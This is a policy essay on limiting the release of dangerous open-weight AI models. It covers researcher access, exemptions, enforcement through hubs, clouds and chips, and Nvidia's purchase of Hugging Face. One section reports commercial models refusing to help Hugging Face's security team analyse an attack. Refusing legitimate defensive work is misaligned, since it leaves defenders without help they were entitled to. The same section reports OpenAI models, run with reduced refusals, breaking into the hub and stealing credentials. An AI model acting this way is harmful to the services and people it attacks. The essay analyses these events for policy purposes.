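The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges large online platforms to give public-interest researchers certain data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes how the watchdog AlgorithmWatch used the act to look for apps that undress people in photographs. Apple's and Google's app stores made access to data fairly straightforward, but Meta attached burdensome rules, some of which made it harder to report the material the researchers found.

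The social network X refused AlgorithmWatch's June 2025 application, saying it failed to show a connection with the risks named in the act. Other researchers had received the same reply, word for word. AlgorithmWatch complained in July, then wrote to individual employees, and got no answer. At the end of 2025, two years after opening the case, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data.

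This is one organisation's account of its own applications, so it can't be used to estimate how often platforms refuse overall. But it shows that a legal right may be of little use to a researcher with a one-year grant if the company decides first and the regulator takes two years to correct a wrong decision. Access to a dangerous model would be harder to win than access to public posts, since the company could cite safety to justify refusing. The company would also be deciding on research that might embarrass it.

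### The July 2026 break-in

The best-known recent case of a closed service refusing legitimate work involved security defenders rather than academics. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an attacking system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so the company used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable.

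The security team used GLM 5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or their accounts flagged during an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, concluded that the safeguards had impaired defence and that limiting American models on tasks Chinese models perform only made the United States less competitive.

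The case shows that a filter can lock out a genuine defender at the worst possible time, and that an open model can solve the problem without sending stolen credentials to another company. The Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM 5.2 only in mid-June, and Forlini cites a report that it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A release limit set at that level of capability would have covered GLM 5.2, and Hugging Face would have had to enforce the limit on its own site.

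The case is weaker evidence that defenders need unrestricted publication. A closed provider could approve security teams in advance, as Anthropic had done for Mythos. Nobody has reported trying an older or smaller open model on the same records, so a model well below the limit might have been good enough. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to vet a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

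The episode also does not settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models were responsible, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). OpenAI had been running them with reduced refusals to measure their full offensive ability, as Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* explains. The attack therefore came from closed models whose developer had loosened the safeguards, so it is not evidence of how often criminals use open ones.

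### Two earlier attempts to exempt research

Security researchers have already faced an export control that covered their tools. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries coordinated their export controls, added systems for creating and operating "intrusion software" to its control list. The aim was to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But researchers use similar tools to find flaws, and they often have to send details of those flaws abroad to the company that can fix them.

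In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which would have required licences for much of this work, including some exchanges between colleagues of different nationalities. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and never put the proposal into force. Other members had already adopted the controls. That September, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo at which researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's rules.

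The members revised the controls in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States issued a rule with similar exemptions in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. Because the 2017 exemptions depend on what a person is doing, a self-employed researcher can use them as easily as a large company.

An exemption of this kind would be riskier for model weights than for software flaws. Details of a flaw lose most of their value to attackers once users install the patch. A dangerous model has no equivalent patch, so a copy that leaks from an exempt researcher could remain dangerous for years.

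American copyright law has a longer record of delaying security research. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which created notice and takedown, also bans circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2001 the music industry warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he might face legal action if he presented a paper on the weaknesses of its digital watermarks. He and his colleagues withdrew the paper and presented it some months later. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, a Princeton graduate student, found security holes in software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on people's computers. He waited several weeks to publish while he consulted lawyers, and during that time the computers' owners remained exposed.

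The act contained narrow exceptions for security testing and encryption research from the start, and it lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions every three years. In 2015, seventeen years after the act passed, the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research on many consumer devices, but delayed most of it by a year. The Librarian widened it in 2018 and 2021. The exemption lets researchers break a lock but not distribute tools for breaking it. If an exemption from a release limit worked the same way, a researcher could retrain a prohibited model but not publish the result. Nobody could then check the finding as Hossain and colleagues checked the five defended versions of Llama 3.

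In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a copyright exemption for research on bias and other harms in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the main obstacle was the companies' control over their services, which an exemption would not have changed. A research exemption from a release limit could fail in the same way. Researchers who already had the weights could not be prosecuted, but hubs would not have to supply them. A hub facing liability might prefer to refuse a researcher, since it gains almost nothing from one exempt download.

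### Secure facilities and staged access

A secure facility could solve the leak problem. The researcher would send code to a machine that held the model, and staff or software would check the results before releasing them. Statistical agencies have let researchers use confidential tax and health records this way for decades. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, already lets researchers read and alter the internal numbers of large open models running on its machines. The masked-introspection experiment could probably have run there.

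Retraining is harder to accommodate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its protections, so a facility that allowed retraining would have to keep the resulting model inside. It would also need enough chips. If it had 16 servers, each able to hold one copy of a large model, and each project needed a server for two weeks, it could complete about 416 projects a year with no idle time. That would be more than enough for work on a few frontier models but much too little if the limit covered most models researchers now use.

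A developer might not cooperate. Miller and colleagues note that companies restrict access to closed models because they fear losing intellectual property and revenue. If a foreign developer had published a model in defiance of the limit, the facility could download a copy without the developer's help before the hubs deleted theirs, but it would need legal permission.

Staged access gives a model to small groups first, then to more people if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November. The delay did no obvious lasting harm to research, since 49 of the 258 papers in Miller and colleagues' sample needed GPT-2's weights. But GPT-2 turned out not to be dangerous. A model that kept failing its safety tests would stay at the first stage, and most researchers would never receive it.

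In Britain it is illegal to create sexual images of children, even to test whether an image generator can produce them. Some of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin collected targeted minors, and a British group could not safely have tested how a real model would respond to them. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. The exemption would cover only bodies that ministers had chosen. That restriction is understandable for such material, but a release limit with the same kind of exemption would exclude most academics.

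### Who would qualify

Universities are the easiest applicants to verify, and they do much of the research. Nearly 90% of the papers that Miller and colleagues studied had at least one author at an academic institution. About half had an author at a company, and many of those were collaborations with universities. But a rule that admitted only university staff would exclude important contributors. O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as a group of volunteers on a chat server. The rule would also exclude staff at AlgorithmWatch, which isn't a university.

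A list of trusted safety organisations would be narrower still. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and verified them in about 600. The search missed some, but most of the remaining authors probably had none. The share is also falling, and in 2026 only 150 of 954 papers had a link. MATS, a fellowship programme for people entering the field, led more papers than any other organisation, and its fellows may have no permanent employer to vouch for them.

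Foreign researchers would have the least chance of getting access under an American scheme. In Miller and colleagues' sample, 64% of the papers had authors at American organisations and 38% had authors at Chinese ones, with some overlap. The United States would be unlikely to approve Chinese laboratories for access to a model it considered dangerous, even if the model was Chinese. Researchers in friendly countries could also lose access. An order as broad as the one in June 2026 would have excluded Glarou and Jaggi, who work in Switzerland, and *TamperBench*'s first author, who works in Canada.

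A scheme could reduce these losses by approving projects instead of employers. An independent researcher could submit a plan, work inside a secure facility and have a university or non-profit vouch for them, as volunteers without a legal entity sometimes do when they apply for grants. But each plan would need a reviewer who understood the research, and applicants without a sponsor would be the most likely to wait.

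## How enforcement concentrates power in hubs, clouds and chipmakers

A government would enforce a release limit through hubs, clouds or chipmakers because few people can do without them. The same dependence gives these companies power over open-source developers, who can't easily work without them.

Suppose a share s of all downloads goes through one hub, and a share m of the hub's users would look elsewhere for a model it had removed. Removing a prohibited model then cuts that model's downloads by s(1 − m), which is 72% if s is 90% and m is 20%. A developer whose permitted model is removed, by mistake or to hurt a competitor, loses the same 72% of downloads. Attackers are probably more willing to search than ordinary users. If 80% of them would look elsewhere, removing a prohibited model stops only 18% of their downloads.

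### How concentrated the markets are

Nobody publishes a reliable market share for model hubs. Hugging Face has by far the largest known collection, with more than 3 million models. In mid-2025 Alibaba said that its hub, ModelScope, had more than 70,000 models and 16 million users, so the two hubs are much closer in number of users than in number of models. They compete less than this suggests, because people in mainland China have not had normal access to Hugging Face since 2023.

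Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those shares cover every kind of cloud infrastructure. Someone who needs only 16 chips to run a published model can also rent them from many smaller companies, so the big clouds are a weaker chokepoint for this purpose than their shares suggest.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest came from chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of the chips that other companies can buy is higher. But Nvidia gets about 70% of its revenue from seven companies, according to an estimate by Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. Several of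 those companies are developing their own chips, which could reduce Nvidia's share.

### Why a legal duty favours large hosts

To enforce a release limit, a hub would need lawyers, staff to answer notices and a team able to test models. Much of this costs the same however many customers the hub has. Suppose the fixed part is $3 million a year. The large hub in the table is modelled on Hugging Face, with the same reported number of users and companies and the same annualised revenue, roughly $150 million according to Estrada (2026). The small hub is one two-hundredth the size.

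| | Large hub | Small hub |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 18,000,000 | 90,000 |
| Companies using it | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Annual revenue | $150 million | $750,000 |
| Fixed cost per user | $0.17 | $33 |
| Fixed cost per company | $15 | $3,000 |
| Fixed cost as a share of revenue | 2% | 400% |

Both hubs earn about $8.33 per user. At that rate, a hub needs 7.2 million users before the fixed cost falls to 5% of its revenue. A new hub would have to lose money until then or find a rich owner.

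Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence about the size of such effects. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU residents. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. A release limit might have a similar effect if developers moved to the hub that seemed safest legally. The study doesn't measure how many small suppliers the law drove out of business.

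A government could reduce the fixed cost by supplying a list of prohibited files and paying for the tests. It could also exempt small hubs, but they would then be an obvious place to upload prohibited models, as Hugging Face was for the models that Civitai banned.

### Stricter rules and rivals' products

Large hosts often go further than the law requires. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, a system American law didn't require. Content ID compares YouTube uploads with a library of copyrighted works and lets copyright owners block a video or collect its advertising income without sending a legal notice. Few competitors could afford to build an equivalent.

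Payment companies have also imposed private rules on other businesses. In July 2025 the games shop Steam removed some adult games, and a smaller shop, itch.io, hid all of its adult games from search. Both cited pressure from payment processors. Mastercard said it allowed all lawful purchases, but Steam's owner, Valve, said the processors had pointed to a Mastercard rule against sales that might damage its brand. Developers of lawful games lost sales and struggled to find out which company had made the decision. An AI developer would be in much the same position if a hub removed their model because the hub feared its cloud provider.

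The companies that would enforce a release limit also sell or publish models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all make their own, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. If one of these companies dropped an open model from its cloud catalogue because the model might breach the limit, some customers would switch to a model the company made or partly owned. The company could therefore gain from being too cautious, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had acted to avoid liability or to win business.

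### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Huang announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), about $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, with up to $1 billion set aside to retain employees.

The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, so Estrada concludes that Nvidia is paying mostly for the hub's position in open-source AI. Hugging Face had reportedly refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. Nusca (2026) explains in *It's official* that the investment would have made Nvidia Hugging Face's largest minority shareholder, and that the founders wanted to stay independent.

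Ellerbroek argues that Nvidia gains when models and cloud computing become cheaper, because customers can then spend more on chips. A wide choice of open models could also bring in buyers beyond the seven companies Nvidia now depends on. If he is right, Nvidia has a strong reason to keep many models on the hub, including those from other developers.

The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The questions run alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are also reportedly asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors too, according to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging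 Face一事*. The department is also reviewing the $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip startup.

An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that, by 29 October, the department had not publicly issued a challenge or a "second request", a demand for more documents that extends a merger review. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that the parties still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance.

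Nvidia changed its chief executive twice in the meantime. On 12 November it announced that Jensen Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would take over temporarily. The board reinstated Huang with immediate effect on 23 November, though its chair had said days earlier that the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that the changes did not derail the purchase.

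### What the neutrality pledge leaves out

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and would support rival chips and clouds. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks corporate promises, found that Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator commits it to keeping the platform open, letting people upload and download what they choose, and continuing to support other chipmakers' products. Huang also promised that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips, but that promise is not in the filing. He held no post at the company for eleven days in November.

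Huang's announcement does not mention ranking, search or defaults. Nvidia could keep every promise in it and still list its own models first, feature them on the front page, or preselect its own chips when a user clicks to run a model. EconoTimes reports that the hub would not prioritise Nvidia hardware, which might rule out preselecting its chips. Nvidia could still favour its own models, and Huang says the company has already published more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets on the hub.

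Ranking a model low can matter nearly as much as removing it. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping-comparison service above rivals in search results. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. On desktop computers, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, while the first result on page two received about 1%. People looking for a model may search more patiently than shoppers, but a hub with 3 million models still has to list some ahead of others.

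The pledge does make commercial sense. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted by Axios, argues that neutrality keeps developers on the site. If researchers who use AMD's chips left, the hub would become less valuable to everyone else. That incentive protects users best against conspicuous abuse. Few users would leave over a small change to the order of search results, and most would never notice one.

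Developers would also have trouble enforcing the pledge. Shareholders can sometimes sue over misleading statements in a securities filing, but a developer whose model drops in the rankings has no contract with Nvidia about its position. The Justice Department could ask for binding terms, including on ranking and defaults, as a condition of allowing the purchase.

### If Nvidia also had to enforce a release limit

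A release limit would give Nvidia, as the hub's owner, a legal reason to delay or remove competitors' models. Suppose AMD uploads a model designed for its own chips, and Nvidia uploads a similar model the same week. If the hub approves Nvidia's model in a day and holds AMD's for a two-week safety review, Nvidia's will get the early downloads and derivatives. AMD could complain, but Nvidia could reply that the law requires careful checks.

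The checks would also give Nvidia information about the plans of developers it competes with. Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told Axios that owning the hub would show Nvidia which models and datasets were gaining ground weeks before the public knew. A hub enforcing a release limit might also ask developers for test results and details of their training data before publication.

Nvidia also has a reason to remove too little. Large open models sell chips, so it might be too lenient with a popular but dangerous model. secwatch.observer's summary of the purchase filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), lists as a new risk factor the possibility that government restrictions on open-source models could affect the platform. A regulator would be relying on Nvidia to enforce rules that could hurt its own business.

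Joint ownership would also put more of the enforcement system at risk from one failure. The July 2026 break-in showed that an attacker can get inside the main hub. If the same company held the hub's removal list and the keys to controls inside chips, an intruder or a dishonest employee might be able to reach both.

### Controls inside the chip

The chip-level proposals closest to becoming law concern chips' location. As introduced in the House and Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill is meant to curb smuggling.

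One method uses the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres.

A smuggler can slow the reply down but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear close. But an honest owner with a slow connection can fail the test, and somebody then has to decide whether to treat the failure as evidence of smuggling.

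A location check doesn't reveal which model a chip is running. A stronger design, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new permission signed with a secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, examines this design. The key's holder could cut off a particular customer, but an approved customer could still run any model on the chip.

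To enforce a release limit directly, the chip would have to recognise prohibited weights. A chip that compared fingerprints would miss a prohibited model as soon as somebody changed one weight. A chip could instead refuse every model without an approved signature, as a games console refuses unapproved games. Every derivative would then need approval before anyone could run it, even one a student made with an hour of retraining. Hugging Face alone receives nearly 3,000 new models a day, so whoever issued the signatures would become the licensing authority for most AI development. The location bill would not require this kind of check.

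A chipmaker that held the keys could refuse permission to a competitor's customers. A government that held them could cut off another country during a trade dispute, and foreign buyers would know this when they chose a supplier. Splitting the key among three organisations, so that any two must agree, reduces the danger of one acting alone. But if chips stop unless two of the three renew permission, two organisations can still shut them all down by doing nothing. Letting chips run until two of the three order them to stop avoids this, because a refusal to act would then shut nothing down.

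Nvidia has opposed remote shutdown. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected security risks in its H20 chip. Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because attackers could exploit them. By December 2025 Nvidia had nevertheless built optional software that lets data-centre operators track where their chips are. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, but Reber's security argument doesn't depend on it, because attackers with a stolen shutdown key could shut down chips in hospitals and laboratories that had never run a prohibited model.

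### Government pressure without a law

Officials can sometimes get an intermediary to act without a statute. In December 2010, a day after Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff contacted Amazon, the company stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing American diplomatic cables. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that a government inquiry was the reason, but outsiders couldn't easily check this.

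In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered how far officials may go in pressuring companies to drop a customer. Maria Vullo led the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. She had also sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA. Several companies cut ties with the group.

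The court held unanimously that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade companies, but they may not threaten a company with government punishment to make it suppress somebody's speech. An official could explain to a model hub why a model seemed dangerous. Offering to drop an unrelated investigation in exchange for the model's removal would look much more like Vullo's alleged offer.

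This protection has gaps. In 2025 an appeals court ruled for Vullo anyway, because the law had not been clearly established when she acted. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who said officials had pressed social networks to delete their posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that the pressure probably caused specific deletions. A developer would face the same difficulty if a hub removed a model after a private call from an official and cited its own policy. The developer would also have to persuade a court that model weights count as speech.

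Nvidia is unusually exposed to such pressure because it needs export licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. If Nvidia owned the hub, officials could hint that future licences depended on removing Chinese models, though there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

Huang's reinstatement also showed how close Nvidia and the US government have become. Nvidia said that input from senior levels of the government had made its board confident that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump publicly praised the decision, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). The board had a legitimate reason to consult the government, because a board committee was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort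 had targeted Huang. Still, a company whose board relies on the government's view of its chief executive may find it hard to refuse an informal request about a model.

### Whether limits would entrench the leading closed laboratories

Critics of release limits often accuse the leading closed laboratories of using safety concerns to get rid of cheaper competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were creating fear that AI would lead to human extinction.

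The price difference makes the accusation plausible. At the prices Tom's Hardware reported, a company that generates a billion output tokens a month would pay $870 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50,000 for Claude Fable 5. The models are not equally capable, and if a limit removed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, some customers would switch to another open model. But each open model removed would reduce the pressure on closed laboratories to cut their prices.

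How much the closed laboratories gained would depend on where the limit was set and whether it moved. If it covered only a few models with dangerous cyber capabilities, most businesses could still choose from many open models. Open models now trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by roughly four to seven months, and a fixed limit would widen that gap. If open models stayed at today's level for two years while closed models kept improving, the gap would grow to between 28 and 31 months. A regulator could prevent some of that growth by raising the limit as defences improved, or by allowing publication of models that passed a safety test.

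The companies' public positions only partly fit the accusation, since Anthropic opposes a general ban on open weights. The mandatory testing its chief executive wants could still favour Anthropic, because it can keep fixing a closed model after release, while an open developer has to fix problems before publishing. On the other side, Nvidia profits from cheap open models, though it has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These commercial motives are a reason to check the companies' evidence, but they don't determine whether a model is dangerous.

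### Can law and competition restrain the intermediaries?

Hubs and clouds can already refuse any model they like, but a legal duty gives them a new reason to do so and a respectable excuse when a competitor complains. The duty could also make the government less willing to break up a dominant company or block its acquisitions. If the Justice Department wanted to stop Nvidia from buying the main hub, for example, security officials might object because they find it convenient to deal with one owner.

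Clear public rules might reduce the companies' discretion. A law could define prohibited models narrowly, require a written reason for each removal, and punish a hub that removed other models and claimed the law required it. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give users reasons for removing their content. Larger platforms must also handle internal appeals and cooperate with certified outside dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding.

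These procedures help most when the rule is precise. If a regulator lists an exact file, an appeals body can check whether the hub removed the right one. But if the law prohibits models that offer "significant assistance" to attackers, the hub makes policy every time it interprets the phrase, and the appeals body has to run expensive tests before it can disagree. The hub could also still remove lawful models under its own terms unless legislation prevented it.

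Neutrality duties could cover the ranking and defaults that Huang's pledge leaves out, but they would probably work slowly. In the Google case, the European Commission opened its investigation in 2010, imposed the fine in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024, and few young AI companies could wait that long. In the United States, such a duty might also be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and ordering other people's posts in a feed is generally protected expression, and a hub could argue that ranking models is similar. A condition that Nvidia accepted to get its purchase approved would be easier to defend.

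Competition from other hubs works faster, but it can undermine the limit. If developers can easily move to ModelScope, Hugging Face has less power to mistreat them, but a developer with a prohibited model can move there too. This conflict would be smaller if every major hub followed the same narrow list of prohibited models. If one hub wrongly removed a permitted model, its developer could publish it on another, but no major hub would host a prohibited one. This would require the United States and China to agree on the list, and compliance to be cheap enough for several hubs to survive.

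## Whether developers would stop publishing

A hub can remove only the models that developers upload. If a rule for hubs makes uploading slow or risky, some developers may keep their models to themselves, and outsiders will rarely learn what they withheld.

### How a rule for hosts reaches developers

Suppose a volunteer has retrained an image generator to draw medical diagrams and wants to upload it to a hub that is liable for prohibited models. Judging the model would be expensive for the hub, so it passes the work to her. Its terms require her to name the parent model, describe the training data, supply test results and promise to cover the hub's losses if the model turns out to be prohibited. The law may not require any of this, but she can't upload the model without accepting the terms.

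With the figures used earlier for a liable hub, publishing a model is worth $200 to an individual developer and she would lose $100,000 if it were prohibited, so she will accept a risk of up to 1 in 500. If the paperwork takes two hours that she values at $40 each, the benefit falls to $120 and the highest risk she will accept falls to 1 in 833. A company that expects $2 million from a release could spend $50,000 on lawyers, pay the full $100,000 and still keep $1.85 million.

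Unclear thresholds widen this difference. If the rule prohibits models that give "significant assistance" to attackers, a company can pay for tests or ask the regulator what the phrase means. A volunteer has to guess, and she can avoid the risk by not publishing the model. If the hub closes accounts after one violation, she may also worry about losing her earlier models and her followers.

If a developer withdraws a model because it would help people make nerve agents, the rule has worked as intended. A chilling effect, by contrast, occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear legal or other penalties, as when the volunteer abandons her diagram model for fear of a lawsuit. That fear calls for a clearer rule or a safe harbour. If she abandons the model only because the forms take too long, the loss to users is the same, but the remedy is a shorter form. If she posts it on another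 site instead, she hasn't stopped publishing.

Large companies have more ways to respond than volunteers do, such as negotiating with the hub, hosting the file themselves or excluding one country from the licence. They are also more attractive targets for lawsuits, so they may be more cautious than a volunteer who doubts that anyone will notice her. Exemptions often don't cover volunteers. EFF (2026), the digital-rights group that represented youtube-dl's maintainers, objected to AB 412, a California bill on copyrighted training material, because it exempted universities and governments but not other non-commercial development. The bill's duties would have applied to independent developers who adapt existing models.

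### California's duty on hosting platforms

California will apply a rule of this kind to hubs from 1 January 2027, though for a purpose unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The state's AI Transparency Act is meant to help people recognise AI-made pictures, video and sound. Developers must build in a latent disclosure, a hidden mark that software can read, giving the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for checking the mark. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the legislature was concerned about problems including scams, political disinformation and fake nude images of schoolchildren.

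A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extended the Act to hosts. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. The definition is ungrammatical, but it appears to cover any website or app from which Californians can download a generative system's source code or weights. It sets no minimum size, so it would cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

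A hub is liable only if it acts knowingly, which means something such as a complaint or the uploader's own description must first have alerted it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation per model, a hub that knowingly kept 1,000 non-compliant models online would owe $5 million. The clause that makes each day a separate violation applies to developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders. It does not name hosting platforms, but it might still cover a hub, because large online platforms include file-sharing sites with more than 2 million monthly users.

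Open-weight developers would struggle to meet this duty. An image generator's weights cannot contain the time when someone will later make a picture, so accompanying software has to add the disclosure. Anyone who downloads the weights can delete that software or run the model without it. The Act requires a disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only to the extent technically feasible. A court might read this qualifier as excusing open-weight developers from what they cannot do, or it might decide that a system whose users can switch off the disclosure fails the requirement. Under the second reading, a hub could lawfully offer very few open image generators. A cautious hub would probably ask everyone who uploads an image, video or audio model to certify compliance.

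The Act's disclosures apply only to images, video and audio, so text models are probably exempt. The Act is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a limit on cyber-capable language models, though it is more useful for predicting how developers respond when a host needs proof of something the weights alone can't show.

### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000 amended the Act again, becoming law on 30 September as chapter 861 of the 2026 statutes and taking effect immediately, according to the bill record at CalMatters (2026). It left the hosts' duty unchanged but extended the duty to place disclosures to many more developers. The Act had covered only developers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California.

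The volunteer with the diagram model is therefore responsible for disclosures herself. At $5,000 a day, a month of non-compliance could cost her $150,000, although a prosecutor would have to decide she was worth suing. SB 1000 also made compliance easier by letting her direct users to somebody else's checking tool if it works with her disclosures. Most volunteers could not have built and run their own.

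Most of the public argument was about a different clause, which sets out what a developer must do after learning that someone has modified its system so that the disclosures no longer work.

| Version | Developer's duty |
|---|---|
| Original Act | Revoke the user's licence within 96 hours |
| SB 1000, June 2026 draft | Terminate the licence within 72 hours |
| SB 1000 as enacted | Within 72 hours, either terminate the licence or notify the user of the breach |

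In June GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs in opposing the draft clause. They argued that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that people can build on one another's work without worrying that permission will be withdrawn. A duty to revoke would introduce that worry throughout the chain of software built on a model. The coalition proposed following a European code of practice, under which developers need only tell downstream users about good practice in the documentation. It also pointed out that the law already applied directly to people who modify and deploy a system.

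Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected the argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity that has long campaigned against GitHub. He wrote that permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add terms, so a developer could add one that satisfied the Act. The GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms, already ends for anyone who breaks it. It also forbids distribution by anyone who cannot obey both the licence and the law. He added that GitHub had not named a single model whose distribution the Act would prevent, and that the widely used generative systems were not open source.

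His point about the missing example is fair, but Black Forest Labs has itself published an image generator under the permissive Apache licence, so suitable examples exist. His reading of the GPL also does little to reassure anyone worried about publication, because under it a conflict would require everyone in the chain to stop distributing the work, which is what the critics feared. Someone replying to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy raised another difficulty. Open-source licences permit people to revise the code, so a user who removes the disclosures hasn't broken the licence, and a developer who terminated that user's licence could be in breach.

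Supporters of termination wanted to stop people from removing the disclosures. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people record and preserve video evidence, told the bill's sponsor in August that provenance information tends to disappear after a system leaves its developer's control. It argued that the legislature should keep the termination duty because a developer's own compliance protects nobody once a user has altered the system.

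The enacted clause gives the critics much of what they wanted, but a notice starts a longer process. The user must restore the disclosures or stop using the system, and report back within 96 hours. If the user does neither, or doesn't reply, the developer must report them to the state's Attorney General. The developer has no duty to monitor anyone, and the process applies only to an identifiable user, so a volunteer developer may never face it. But a volunteer who reads a complaint about a named account now has three days to act on it, which makes it safer not to read complaints.

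### Warnings about earlier rules

California had been through a larger version of this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from their models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, which was more than any volunteer was spending. But the developers of those models would have remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million.

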